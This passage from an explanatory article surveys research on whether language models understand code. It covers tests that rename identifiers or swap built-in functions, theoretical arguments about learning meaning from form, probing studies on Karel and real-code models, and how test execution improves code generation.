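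The training method made a large difference to the harmful memorization score, which multiplies the similarity by the fall in success. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on some BigCodeBench problems and tested it on others. Training it to imitate reference solutions raised its success rate on the original problems from 25.9% to 27.6%, but also raised the score from 0.07 to 0.18. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded working code, raised the success rate to 26.8% and left the score almost unchanged at 0.08. Neither version had trained on the test problems, so the imitating model's higher score can't come from recalling their answers. That model apparently relied more on familiar patterns, even where the request called for something else.

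## Tests that rename identifiers and keep the program's behaviour

Many of the familiar patterns in a program are in its names, and researchers can change those without changing the task. Python ignores what a name means, so a renamed function returns the same results as long as every use of the name changes too. (The main exceptions are programs that look up names as text while they run.) These three functions all check for a palindrome:

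```python
# Informative names
def is_palindrome(text):
    backwards = text[::-1]
    return text == backwards

# Neutral names
def func0(para0):
    var0 = para0[::-1]
    return para0 == var0

# Misleading names
def count_vowels(sentence):
    vowels = sentence[::-1]
    return sentence == vowels
```

All three return `True` for "level" and `False` for "label". A reader can work this out by following the steps in any of them, though they may need to read the last one twice. If a model answers correctly for the first function but not for the others, it was probably relying partly on the names.

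### Swapping two built-in functions

Python lets a program reassign even its built-in functions. Normally `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it, but one line can exchange them:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` returns an object's length and `len` displays its argument, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then crash.

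Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 prompts from documented functions in public GitHub projects. For each prompt, they picked two built-in functions used in the body and added a line above the signature that swapped their names. The swap made the original body wrong and a copy with the two names exchanged correct. Every model, in all seven families tested, gave the wrong body a higher probability than the correct one every time.

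In some families, larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. The correlation between size and loss (both on a logarithmic scale) was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for Meta's OPT models. CodeGen, which Salesforce trained on code, showed no clear trend. Codex improved with size, but the comparison included only two sizes.

This pattern follows from training models to predict code. Hardly any file swaps built-in functions, so a better predictor of ordinary code should favour the ordinary body more strongly, even when a swap makes it wrong. Some of the models had probably also seen the wrong body in training, because it was the original text from a public project.

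These reasons explain the chat models' results less well. Their developers didn't provide probabilities, so the researchers showed each model both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose the right one 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 50%. In a few longer conversations, hints didn't lead GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to the right answer either. The study predates models that reason at length before answering.

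### Taking the names away

Uninformative names are more common in programs than swapped built-in functions. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in working programs and asked models to predict the output. They used ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. In a first experiment, renaming lowered single-attempt accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench.

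They then tried four kinds of renaming with GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. These are the averages over the four models:

| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look almost alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
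| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

The models did worst with look-alike strings, which make variables hard to tell apart. They did better with the false meanings in the last row, which suggests that false meanings are not the main problem. Part of the loss probably comes from confusing the variables rather than from missing the hints in their names.

The samples are small because the researchers kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 percentage points, so the drop of about 4 points with placeholders amounts to one or two programs. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) used 1,922 and 1,378 Java cases and also found lower accuracy on rewritten programs, but its rewriting included changes other than renaming, such as adding code that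 never runs.

Le and colleagues also tested whether names help a model recall an answer. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output for the old input. On the contest programs, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it 9, 5 and 3 times, and DeepSeek V3 never did. Familiar names therefore seem to lead some models to repeat memorised outputs.

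GPT-4o scored the models' summaries of the code, including its own, against reference descriptions. For whole classes in ClassEval, renaming lowered the score of GPT-4o's own summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other models lost 11 to 20 points. GPT-4o recognized one class as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but after renaming it described changes to a grid line by line. On contest code, three of the models lost only 3 to 6 points and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Names in contest code are typically two characters long, so renaming removes little information.

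A summary should describe what a program is for, and names are legitimate evidence of that. A model may therefore score lower on summaries after identifiers are renamed even if it follows the code. Predicting the program's output is a fairer test because the names don't affect the right answer.

### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed a program's names in steps from informative to misleading, using a method they call Face/Off. It replaces the names with similar ones, with placeholders such as `func0`, or with names from an unrelated "donor" program.

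For code completion, they used HumanEval problems with the English description removed. Each model saw the signature and the first few lines of the reference solution and wrote the rest, which the researchers checked with the usual tests:

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
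| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholder names lowered scores only a little, though DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. The donor's names lowered every model's score by 17% to 34% of its original value.

One problem asks for the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a list's numbers from their mean. With a donor's names, it began like this:

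```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line calculates the mean. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had solved the problem with placeholders, continued with code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference between the two counts.

It's debatable whether this was a mistake. The name and the calculation point to different functions, and without the description, nothing else in the prompt shows which one the programmer wanted. The good results with placeholders also need careful interpretation, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 may have recognised some of the functions. It finished 89% of them from a few opening lines, with neither a description nor a meaningful name. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could affect their scores.

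Better evidence that names mislead models comes from a task where the code determines the answer. The models saw a program with two descriptions, its own and the donor's, and chose the one that fitted. With the original names, three of the four models were right about 99% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 93% of the time. With the donor's names, the three fell to between 73% and 79%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 52%, close to guessing. Replacing the names with placeholders made almost no difference to the three, so the false names caused their errors, not the loss of the true ones. The donor's names also made the models' own summaries more like the donor's description, though the summaries stayed closer to the correct one.

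Renaming has almost no effect when the nearby code gives the model enough information without the name. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the types of 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

The researchers tried showing the models examples of renamed code with correct answers, and telling them that names might be false and should first be replaced with placeholders. These prompts improved several summaries of code with misleading names, but none closed the gap with summaries of the original code. Further training on code with placeholders also helped smaller models when names were misleading, but made them worse on the original code. On a measure of overlap with the reference summary, CodeT5 rose from 11.7 to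 15.0 out of 100 with misleading names but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 with the original ones.

### How human readers cope

People also use names as evidence of what code does. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from widely used Java libraries, with the method names hidden. Some developers saw the original variable names, while others saw single letters first and the real names later.

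The original names made the developers much faster on three of the methods. One method reverses part of a list, and developers with the original names understood it in 2.5 to 8 minutes, compared with 7 to 19 minutes for the others. The original names in two other methods were misleading. One of these methods replaces individual characters in a string, but the names of its inputs, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, made readers think it replaced a whole phrase. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start gave the wrong answer, while everyone who started with single letters got it right. The researchers hadn't chosen the methods for their bad names, so such names are probably common.

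A later study, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), tested 50 computer science students on the same task as the models. Using only pencil and paper, the students predicted the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each figure is based on 106 to 131 answers, so chance could easily explain the differences.

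The averages also combine opposite results from the two languages. With misleading names, accuracy fell from 43% to 26% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 50% in Python. The researchers suggest that without helpful names, the Python readers stopped guessing and traced the code. The response times fit this idea, because right answers took longer than wrong ones with misleading names but were quicker for most other versions of the code.

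Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same 20 functions to seven small open models. Five of them were right less than a quarter of the time, which is too low to show much. The other two are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering:

| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
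| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Students with over a year's experience | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models did about as well without the names as with them, but lost 11 to 12 points when the names were false. The experienced students seemed to improve, but their last figure comes from only 27 answers, 15 of them right. The reliable difference is that false names lowered these models' accuracy more than the students' average accuracy. The reasoning models tended to find the same versions of the functions difficult as the students did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 between their accuracy and the students'. The other models' correlations were close to zero.

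### Renaming with frontier models

The strongest models of early 2026 lost less, with one odd exception. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these functions as simple enough for an undergraduate-level programmer to work out mentally. Spiess and colleagues replaced every name with one drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names were ordinary but out of place.

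Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting outputs fell only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.4%. GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.2% to 93.9%, and the 11 open models lost about 3 percentage points on average. But the accuracy of GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's flagship models, fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

Other results in the study suggest that names weren't the main cause:

| Change to the test | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
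| None | 99% |
| New names | 75.8% |
| Code rearranged, with the same behaviour | 76.4% |
| New inputs | 79.6% |
| Same code and inputs, with instructions to consider types and errors | 76.2% |

Any change to the original test, even to the instructions, lowered GPT-5.2's score to between 76% and 80%. That seems to be the model's normal level under these conditions, and the 99% is the unusual result. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the answers to CRUXEval, which had been public for about two years. A difference in settings between runs could also produce this pattern. The researchers used the default settings, under which GPT-5.2 does not reason before answering, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*. The drop therefore shows little about what the model can do when it works through the steps. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano held up better because compressing a model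 can make it less prone to memorising.

### Predicting the output of longer programs

CRUXEval has become too easy for the strongest models, and a model that can run code doesn't have to predict anything. In a pilot reported in *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, half of which ask for an input instead of an output. Weaker models still make mistakes on it, especially with strings. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), a model trained on records of running programs predicted 85.0% of the outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions, which is consistent with the difficulty models have with individual letters inside tokens.

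*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) provides a harder test, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each program has an input that makes it run for a short time and another that makes it run longer. In one contest program, a loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models also had to give the values of chosen variables partway through the loop, and they couldn't run any code:

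| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

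Reasoning made more difference than the choice of model. Without it, a model has to answer almost at once, and even GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on more than half of the short runs. Reasoning lets a model write down each step, but it still makes more mistakes when there are more steps. Longer inputs also change the values, which branches of the code run and sometimes the length of the answer, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

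The study didn't include any GPT-6 or Claude models, and it kept the programs' original names. Its hardest programs were 30 runs of a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about them, and the other six model settings got none right.

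## Whether text alone can teach what code does

People tend to say that a model understands a program when it predicts the program's output correctly. Researchers use "understand" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about language models and code comes from confusing these meanings.

Understanding can mean correct behaviour on new cases, such as writing a working function for a problem that wasn't in the training text. It can also mean tracking what the code does. While a model processes `var0 = para0[::-1]`, its activations might record that `var0` now holds the reversed string, even if nobody asks about it. Understanding can also mean *grounding*, a connection between symbols and something outside the text. The palindrome function needs very little grounding because strings are text, but `is_bird(img)` needs a lot, and GPT-J trained only on text, so it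 never had a picture to connect with the word "bird".

A Python interpreter gives the right result for every valid program and keeps an exact record of every variable, but nothing in it connects the name `is_bird` with birds.

### The argument that form is not enough

The linguists Bender and Koller make the best-known case against text-only learning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only to predict form can't learn meaning, because its training data doesn't include that relation.

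Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. The octopus can keep up small talk. But when an islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reuse replies to similarly worded messages, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with an object.

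In Bender and Koller's more precise example for code, the meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose somebody trains a language model on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous, and use it to argue that the training text has no information about how to run Java, so more of the same text wouldn't help.

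Colleagues objected that GitHub does contain sample inputs and outputs, in unit tests. For example, a test might call a function with "level" and expect `True`. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get the meaning of Java from tests, but only if the learner's developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

This exception covers a lot of real training text. Besides tests, programmers write comments that give a function's result, and people asking for help on Stack Overflow paste in what their program printed. GPT-J was therefore not trained under the conditions Bender and Koller imagined, so its results can't settle their argument. Newer models are even further from those conditions, because some developers add records of running programs to the training text. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) calls next-token prediction a sparse signal for what programs do and describes 1.3 million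 pairs of programs and such records. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), CWM, a model trained on execution records, can reliably predict how Python programs run line by line.

People can write down what a program means, in Bender and Koller's sense, as a list of inputs and outputs, which they can't do for a physical object. Their argument is therefore much weaker for functions on strings and numbers than for language about the physical world.

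### What assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues turned the dispute about unit tests into a mathematical question. A Python test often uses an assertion, a line such as `assert x == 3`, which stops the program if the two sides differ. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a learner that keeps seeing `x = 3; assert x == 3` has a clue to what the equals sign in `x = 3` does.

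To find the most that assertions could ever teach, Merrill and colleagues gave an imaginary learner the right to ask about any assertion. If *e* and *e′* are two expressions, κ is the program text around them, and ⟦*e* | κ⟧ is the value of *e* in that text, the answer to a question is

$$A(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

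The learner has to turn each expression into a representation after a finite number of queries. A separate program then receives two representations and the surrounding text, and must decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. It can't make any queries, so the representations must contain everything it needs about the language. If the program decides correctly for every pair of expressions in every context, the learner can *emulate* the language.

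Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property, since `2+6` is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target, and returns the position of the first match. The first match is `4` for both `2+2` and `1+3`, so the learner returns the same position for both, and a different one for `2+6`. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target itself. It would be far too slow to use, but the proof only has to show that a method exists.

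Python isn't strongly transparent, because `x + 6` depends on what the program has assigned to `x`. For languages like this, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family in which emulation is impossible. Its programs look like this one, with any whole number in place of 7:

```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Every program follows the normal rules of Python, except that `M` has a fixed value that no program states. `M` may be any whole number or infinity, and each value gives a different language in the family. The learner has to work out when `leq()` equals `True`.

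Suppose the learner asks about the versions with 7, 100 and 1,000, and the answer is always that they are equal. These answers fit an infinite `M`, but they also fit an `M` of 1,001, for which the version with 2,000 would print `False`. However large the numbers it asks about, when the learner stops, some finite `M` fits all the answers as well as infinity does. The learner therefore produces the same representations for both values of `M`, and they must be wrong for one of them.

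Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't necessarily carry enough information to emulate a language, which they see as strengthening Bender and Koller's case. But the proof depends heavily on the hidden constant `M`. They point out that anyone who knew `M` could run every program in the family, and that a short series of questions would be enough to find `M` if the numbers in the programs had an upper limit. Real Python has no such constant, so the theorem doesn't show that nobody could learn Python from text.

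The imaginary learner's task is also easier than a language model's in one way, because the learner can ask any question, while a language model sees only the assertions that people happened to write. But it is harder in another way, because the learner fails if it makes a single mistake, whereas a model that ran 99% of programs correctly would be very useful. Researchers therefore have to test whether a real model can learn what programs do from examples.

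### A model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard ran such a test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), using Karel, a teaching language in which a program guides a robot around a grid. They used five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. The robot can't move into an obstacle, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square.

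They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. In the training text, each program came after five pairs of 8-by-8 grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The text did not include the grids in between. They then trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this text, using only next-token prediction.

The model was tested on 10,000 new sets of five grid pairs and wrote one program for each set. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

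The model improved in three stages:

1. For the first half of training, about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` instructions.
2. In the next quarter, its programs became much more varied and it got better at predicting the instructions in the reference programs, but only 25% of its own programs were correct by the end.
3. In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same while the share of correct programs rose to over 90%.

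Jin and Rinard call the second stage syntax acquisition and the third semantics acquisition. Models that write Python similarly master grammar well before correctness, but "syntax" means something looser here. The software restricted the model to program tokens, which guaranteed valid syntax from the start. In the second stage, the model learned which instructions tend to appear and in what patterns.

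During the last stage, the model's programs also became shorter on average than the ones in its training text. If it had only been getting better at imitating those programs, the two averages should have moved closer together. Instead, it was finding more direct ways to produce the right grid.

### Reading the robot's position from the model

To find out whether the model tracked what its programs do, as well as writing correct ones, Jin and Rinard trained three probes, one linear and two small neural networks, on its activations. The probes tried to read three facts as the model wrote: which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting square, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs.

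A probe could be accurate even if the activations contained only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, because the probe might learn Karel's rules during its own training and work out the robot's position itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model's programs and activations, but recalculated where the robot would be if the instructions meant something else, and trained new probes to predict the new positions. If the activations held only the starting grid and the instructions, a probe should be able to learn one set of rules as easily as another.

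They tried two sets of alternative rules. One swaps left and right turns. The other gives every instruction a new action, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward, for example, and `move` turns it left. The table shows the probes' average accuracy over the three facts, for the robot's state after the instructions written so far:

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned |
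|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4% | 59.9% | 54.8% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 83.6% | 81.6% | 73.4% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 85.6% | 83.9% | 82.5% |

Probes always did best under the real rules, which supports the idea that the model's activations reflect what the instructions do. However, the gap for the fully reassigned rules may partly reflect their difficulty. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under those rules, compared with two under the real ones, so its direction would be harder to work out even from a plain list. The swapped rules are a fairer comparison because they mirror the real ones and are equally difficult, apart from the obstacles. The gap there is only 1.7 to 4.5 points, though some of that closeness is expected because a probe that can read the real position can often reflect it to get the mirrored one.

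Some of the gap may also come from the prompt, because the final grids show where the real rules take the robot. When Jin and Rinard replaced those grids with empty ones and had the model read the reference programs, the real rules' advantage over the swapped ones shrank to between 0.1 and 0.7 points. This kind of input was new to the model, so its activations may have been unreliable. The linear probe's small advantage still grew as the model improved, which Jin and Rinard take as support for their view.

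They also checked whether the model was recalling positions from training. Its training programs all had at least six instructions, so the text never directly showed the result of running one to five. The best probe could still read the robot's position after one instruction 93% of the time, and its accuracy fell steadily to 74% after six and 63% after eight. This decline is expected if the model works out the position step by step and its errors accumulate, though the robot also has more possible positions in a longer program.

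### What the robot experiment leaves open

These programs have no loops or conditions. The instructions run in order and each changes the grid once, so tracking a program means applying up to ten small updates. GPT-J's incorrect palindrome functions failed in places such as the limits of a loop or the test in an if-statement, which Karel's five instructions don't have.

The training text also contained what Bender and Koller had left out of theirs. Every program came with five examples of what it does and matched them all. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the claim about pure form. It does count against their reply about unit tests, because an ordinary transformer learned to use the grids just by predicting the next token, without being equipped to interpret them. Code on GitHub is much less orderly than this training text, since many functions have no tests and some have bugs.

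This result is consistent with Merrill and colleagues' theorem, because Karel has one fixed set of rules and no hidden constant, and because a model that gets 92.4% of programs right would still fail the theorem's standard of making no mistakes. The result is also not evidence about grounding, because the robot and its grid exist only as tokens.

### Directions that predict failure in a model of real code

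Models trained on real code are much harder to examine. They represent far more features than they have numbers in each activation, so a single number can respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to untangle this. It rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of directions *d*ⱼ from a large dictionary, using as few of them as possible:

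$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

Each *a*ⱼ is the strength of one direction, *b* is a constant, and ‖*a*‖₀ counts the strengths that aren't zero. The setting λ balances accurate reconstruction against using few directions. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable feature.

The October 2025 study *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, using the short Python problems in MBPP. The researchers looked for directions whose strength differed between problems the model went on to solve and problems it failed. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the directions can only predict failure from the problem and can't detect a bug in a finished program.

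The best direction for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of warnings that are right, with recall, the share of failures that get a warning. The study calls this reliable enough for an error alarm, but an alarm that always went off would score about the same. The model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so such an alarm would have a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The direction's AUC, which constant warnings don't improve, was only about 0.6.

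The researchers then added one such direction to the model's activations as it wrote, to test whether these directions affect the code. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs, including a character-counting program that had set every count to zero, but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's success rate, it would fix about 28 programs and break 44 for every 1,000 problems. The researchers suggest adding the direction only when the model is likely to fail, which would require a better way to predict failure.

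Completely removing the same direction from the model broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while removing an unrelated direction broke 19.0%. In the published example, the model wrote comments instead of working code. The direction therefore seems necessary for writing code at all, which is different from making the code correct.

### Whether models follow examples or words

The study also reports that successful code generation depends on the model attending to the test cases in the prompt rather than the description. Adding the helpful direction raised the share of attention on the tests by 14.6 percentage points, while adding a direction linked to wrong code lowered it by 12.7 points. Both directions reduced attention to the description.

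This evidence is weak because it shows how attention shifts when researchers push the model, and doesn't compare ordinary successes with ordinary failures. The push towards wrong code was also about ten times as strong as the other push, and it made the model repeat the digit 8.

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* checks the idea by changing what the tests require. One description asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list but doesn't specify the order of the result. In one version of the prompt, the example turns `[3, 1, 3, 2]` into `[3, 1, 2]`, keeping the original order, and in the other it gives `[1, 2, 3]`, which is sorted. Only the expected outputs differ, so a model that follows them should write two different functions. The researchers wrote 20 such pairs of rules, made six versions of each with different inputs, and ran every function on new inputs.

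The rule that models usually chose without examples was nearly always the first of each pair. The table shows how often they followed the less usual rule when examples or words called for it, and how often they followed both rules when given examples of each:

| Model | Less usual rule, from examples | Less usual rule, from words | Both rules, from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 21.1% | 65.0% | 11.1% |
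| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.5% | 88.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 66.9% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.3% | 100% | 65.8% |

Every model followed a rule more reliably when a sentence stated it than when three examples showed it. The two largest wrote both functions correctly every time when the description named the rule, so their difficulty was in inferring the rule from examples rather than in programming. When the examples showed the less usual rule, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs still followed the usual one. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made the inference harder.

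Examples still helped. On MBPP+, all five models succeeded more often when given inputs with correct outputs than when given the same inputs alone. But the results don't support the sparse-autoencoder study's recommendation to give tests priority over a clear description. They also suggest that models of real code learn less from an example than the Karel model did, perhaps because Karel's training text always put examples before programs.

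### What probes show about real code

Vasson and colleagues probed for eleven jobs that variables do, taken from a classification developed for human programmers in the psychology of programming. They used automatic rules to label 1.7 million variables in 126,926 real files. When only one of two similar variables had a given job, the probes usually scored that variable higher, with an AUC of about 0.91.

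The harder test compared original code with copies edited so that a variable no longer had its job. A classifier that saw only short sequences of characters ranked the original higher 75% of the time. The probes averaged 81% to 88%, so much of the signal is in the surface text. The probes were worse at yes-or-no decisions than at ranking. At the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, the probes still classified the variable as having its old job in 68% to 71% of the edited copies.

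Across three Gemma models, removing a job's direction from the activations made the job disappear from the program in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random directions did nearly as well, as adding them had.

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares when a probe can read an answer from a model's activations with when the model can use it. The researchers tested 16 models on short Python programs with loops, conditions and function calls, where the answer was always a single digit. They used a probe to check each layer for the answer. They also copied the activation from that layer into a prompt that contained the question but no code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the calculation. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the probe could read the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could produce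 it, more than a third of the model's depth. The gap may be shorter in a normal run, where those layers can also draw on the code. But a successful probe doesn't mean that the model can already use what the probe reads.

Unlike the straight-line Karel programs, these programs include loops. When the researchers wrote the same calculation once as a loop and once as separate lines, the probes could read the answer at about the same depth in both. The loop caused trouble later, as the model turned the answer into a form it could use.

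When a probe reads the right answer from a model that answers wrongly, it doesn't follow that the model "knows" more than it shows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why with a simple case in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a model scores two answers, A and B, and picks whichever has the higher score. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model picks A every time, yet anyone who looks at B's score can tell which answer is correct. A probe that beats the model's choice may therefore have found only information that the final scores already contain.

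Their experiments fit this explanation. Six models tracked a variable's value through short Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one about 6 to 9 times as often as guessing among the values in the prompt would. But the right value often had the model's second-highest score, and no probe did better than reading the model's scores directly.

The probes did worse on ordinary programs. For solutions to MBPP and HumanEval problems, probes trained to read a variable's final value were about as accurate as guessing among the values already in the prompt. In a task about moving items between boxes, they read an item's starting box correctly 54% to 87% of the time but its current box at most 29% of the time, so they were mostly reading what the prompt stated. Ravulapalli and Chadha argue that a decisive test needs values that never appear in the prompt, enough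 wrong answers to study, and a comparison with the model's own scores. None of their tests on ordinary programs met all three conditions.

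## What running the code adds

Next-token training never runs any code, so in training `s[::-1]`, which reverses a string, and `s[::1]`, which leaves it unchanged, are just two texts that differ by one symbol. A test that calls each function with "label" distinguishes them, because the first returns "lebal" and the second returns "label".

Developers can use test results to choose the code a model trains on, to pick one of several completions, or to reward the model during further training. They can also let the model run its own code while it works.

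### Training on functions that pass

Codex learned from 159 GB of Python files, including scripts, configuration files and files that only store data. To make Codex-S, Chen and colleagues trained it further on standalone functions that passed tests. About 10,000 of the training problems came from programming contests and interview-practice websites. These sites often hide their full tests, so the researchers built tests from the examples in the problem statements, or submitted deliberately wrong solutions to extract more.

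Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects that run their tests automatically after every change, a practice called continuous integration. The researchers ran those tests and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function the tests called, so that each recording could serve as a unit test. Millions of functions were candidates, but many don't take inputs and return outputs, and most of the objects they handle can't be saved and restored elsewhere.

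The researchers filtered the problems by having the 12-billion-parameter Codex write 100 solutions to each one. If none passed, they dropped the problem as ambiguous or too hard. They repeated the check several times to remove problems whose results changed from run to run.

Codex-S then learned to predict the reference solutions token by token, as in ordinary training. Running the code affected only which functions it imitated. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt, compared with 28.8% for Codex. Across all model sizes, the average gain was 6.5 percentage points with one attempt and 15.1 points with 100. The correctness of the training functions may not explain the whole gain, because the new training problems also had HumanEval's format, a docstring followed by one self-contained function.

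### Choosing among several attempts

Codex-S solved 77.5% of the HumanEval problems when it generated 100 completions for each, but this result relied on the benchmark's own tests to choose among them. A programmer asking for a new function usually has no tests.

A few examples can be almost as good as a full set of tests for choosing among a model's programs. Chen and colleagues tried Codex on the introductory problems in APPS, whose descriptions each include three examples of inputs and outputs. Codex solved 4.1% of the problems with one attempt at each. When they generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the three examples and picked from the rest, the rate rose to 22.8%. Using the full set of hidden tests to choose would have raised it to 25.0%.

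Woolf's prompts had no examples. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that a new problem comes without a trusted set of tests. One solution is to have a model write them. *CVeDRL* (2026) describes training a model to write accurate tests that exercise more lines of the program, then using its tests to choose among solutions. But such tests depend on how the model reads the description. If it assumes that a palindrome check should ignore spaces, its tests will reject a function that treats spaces as characters.

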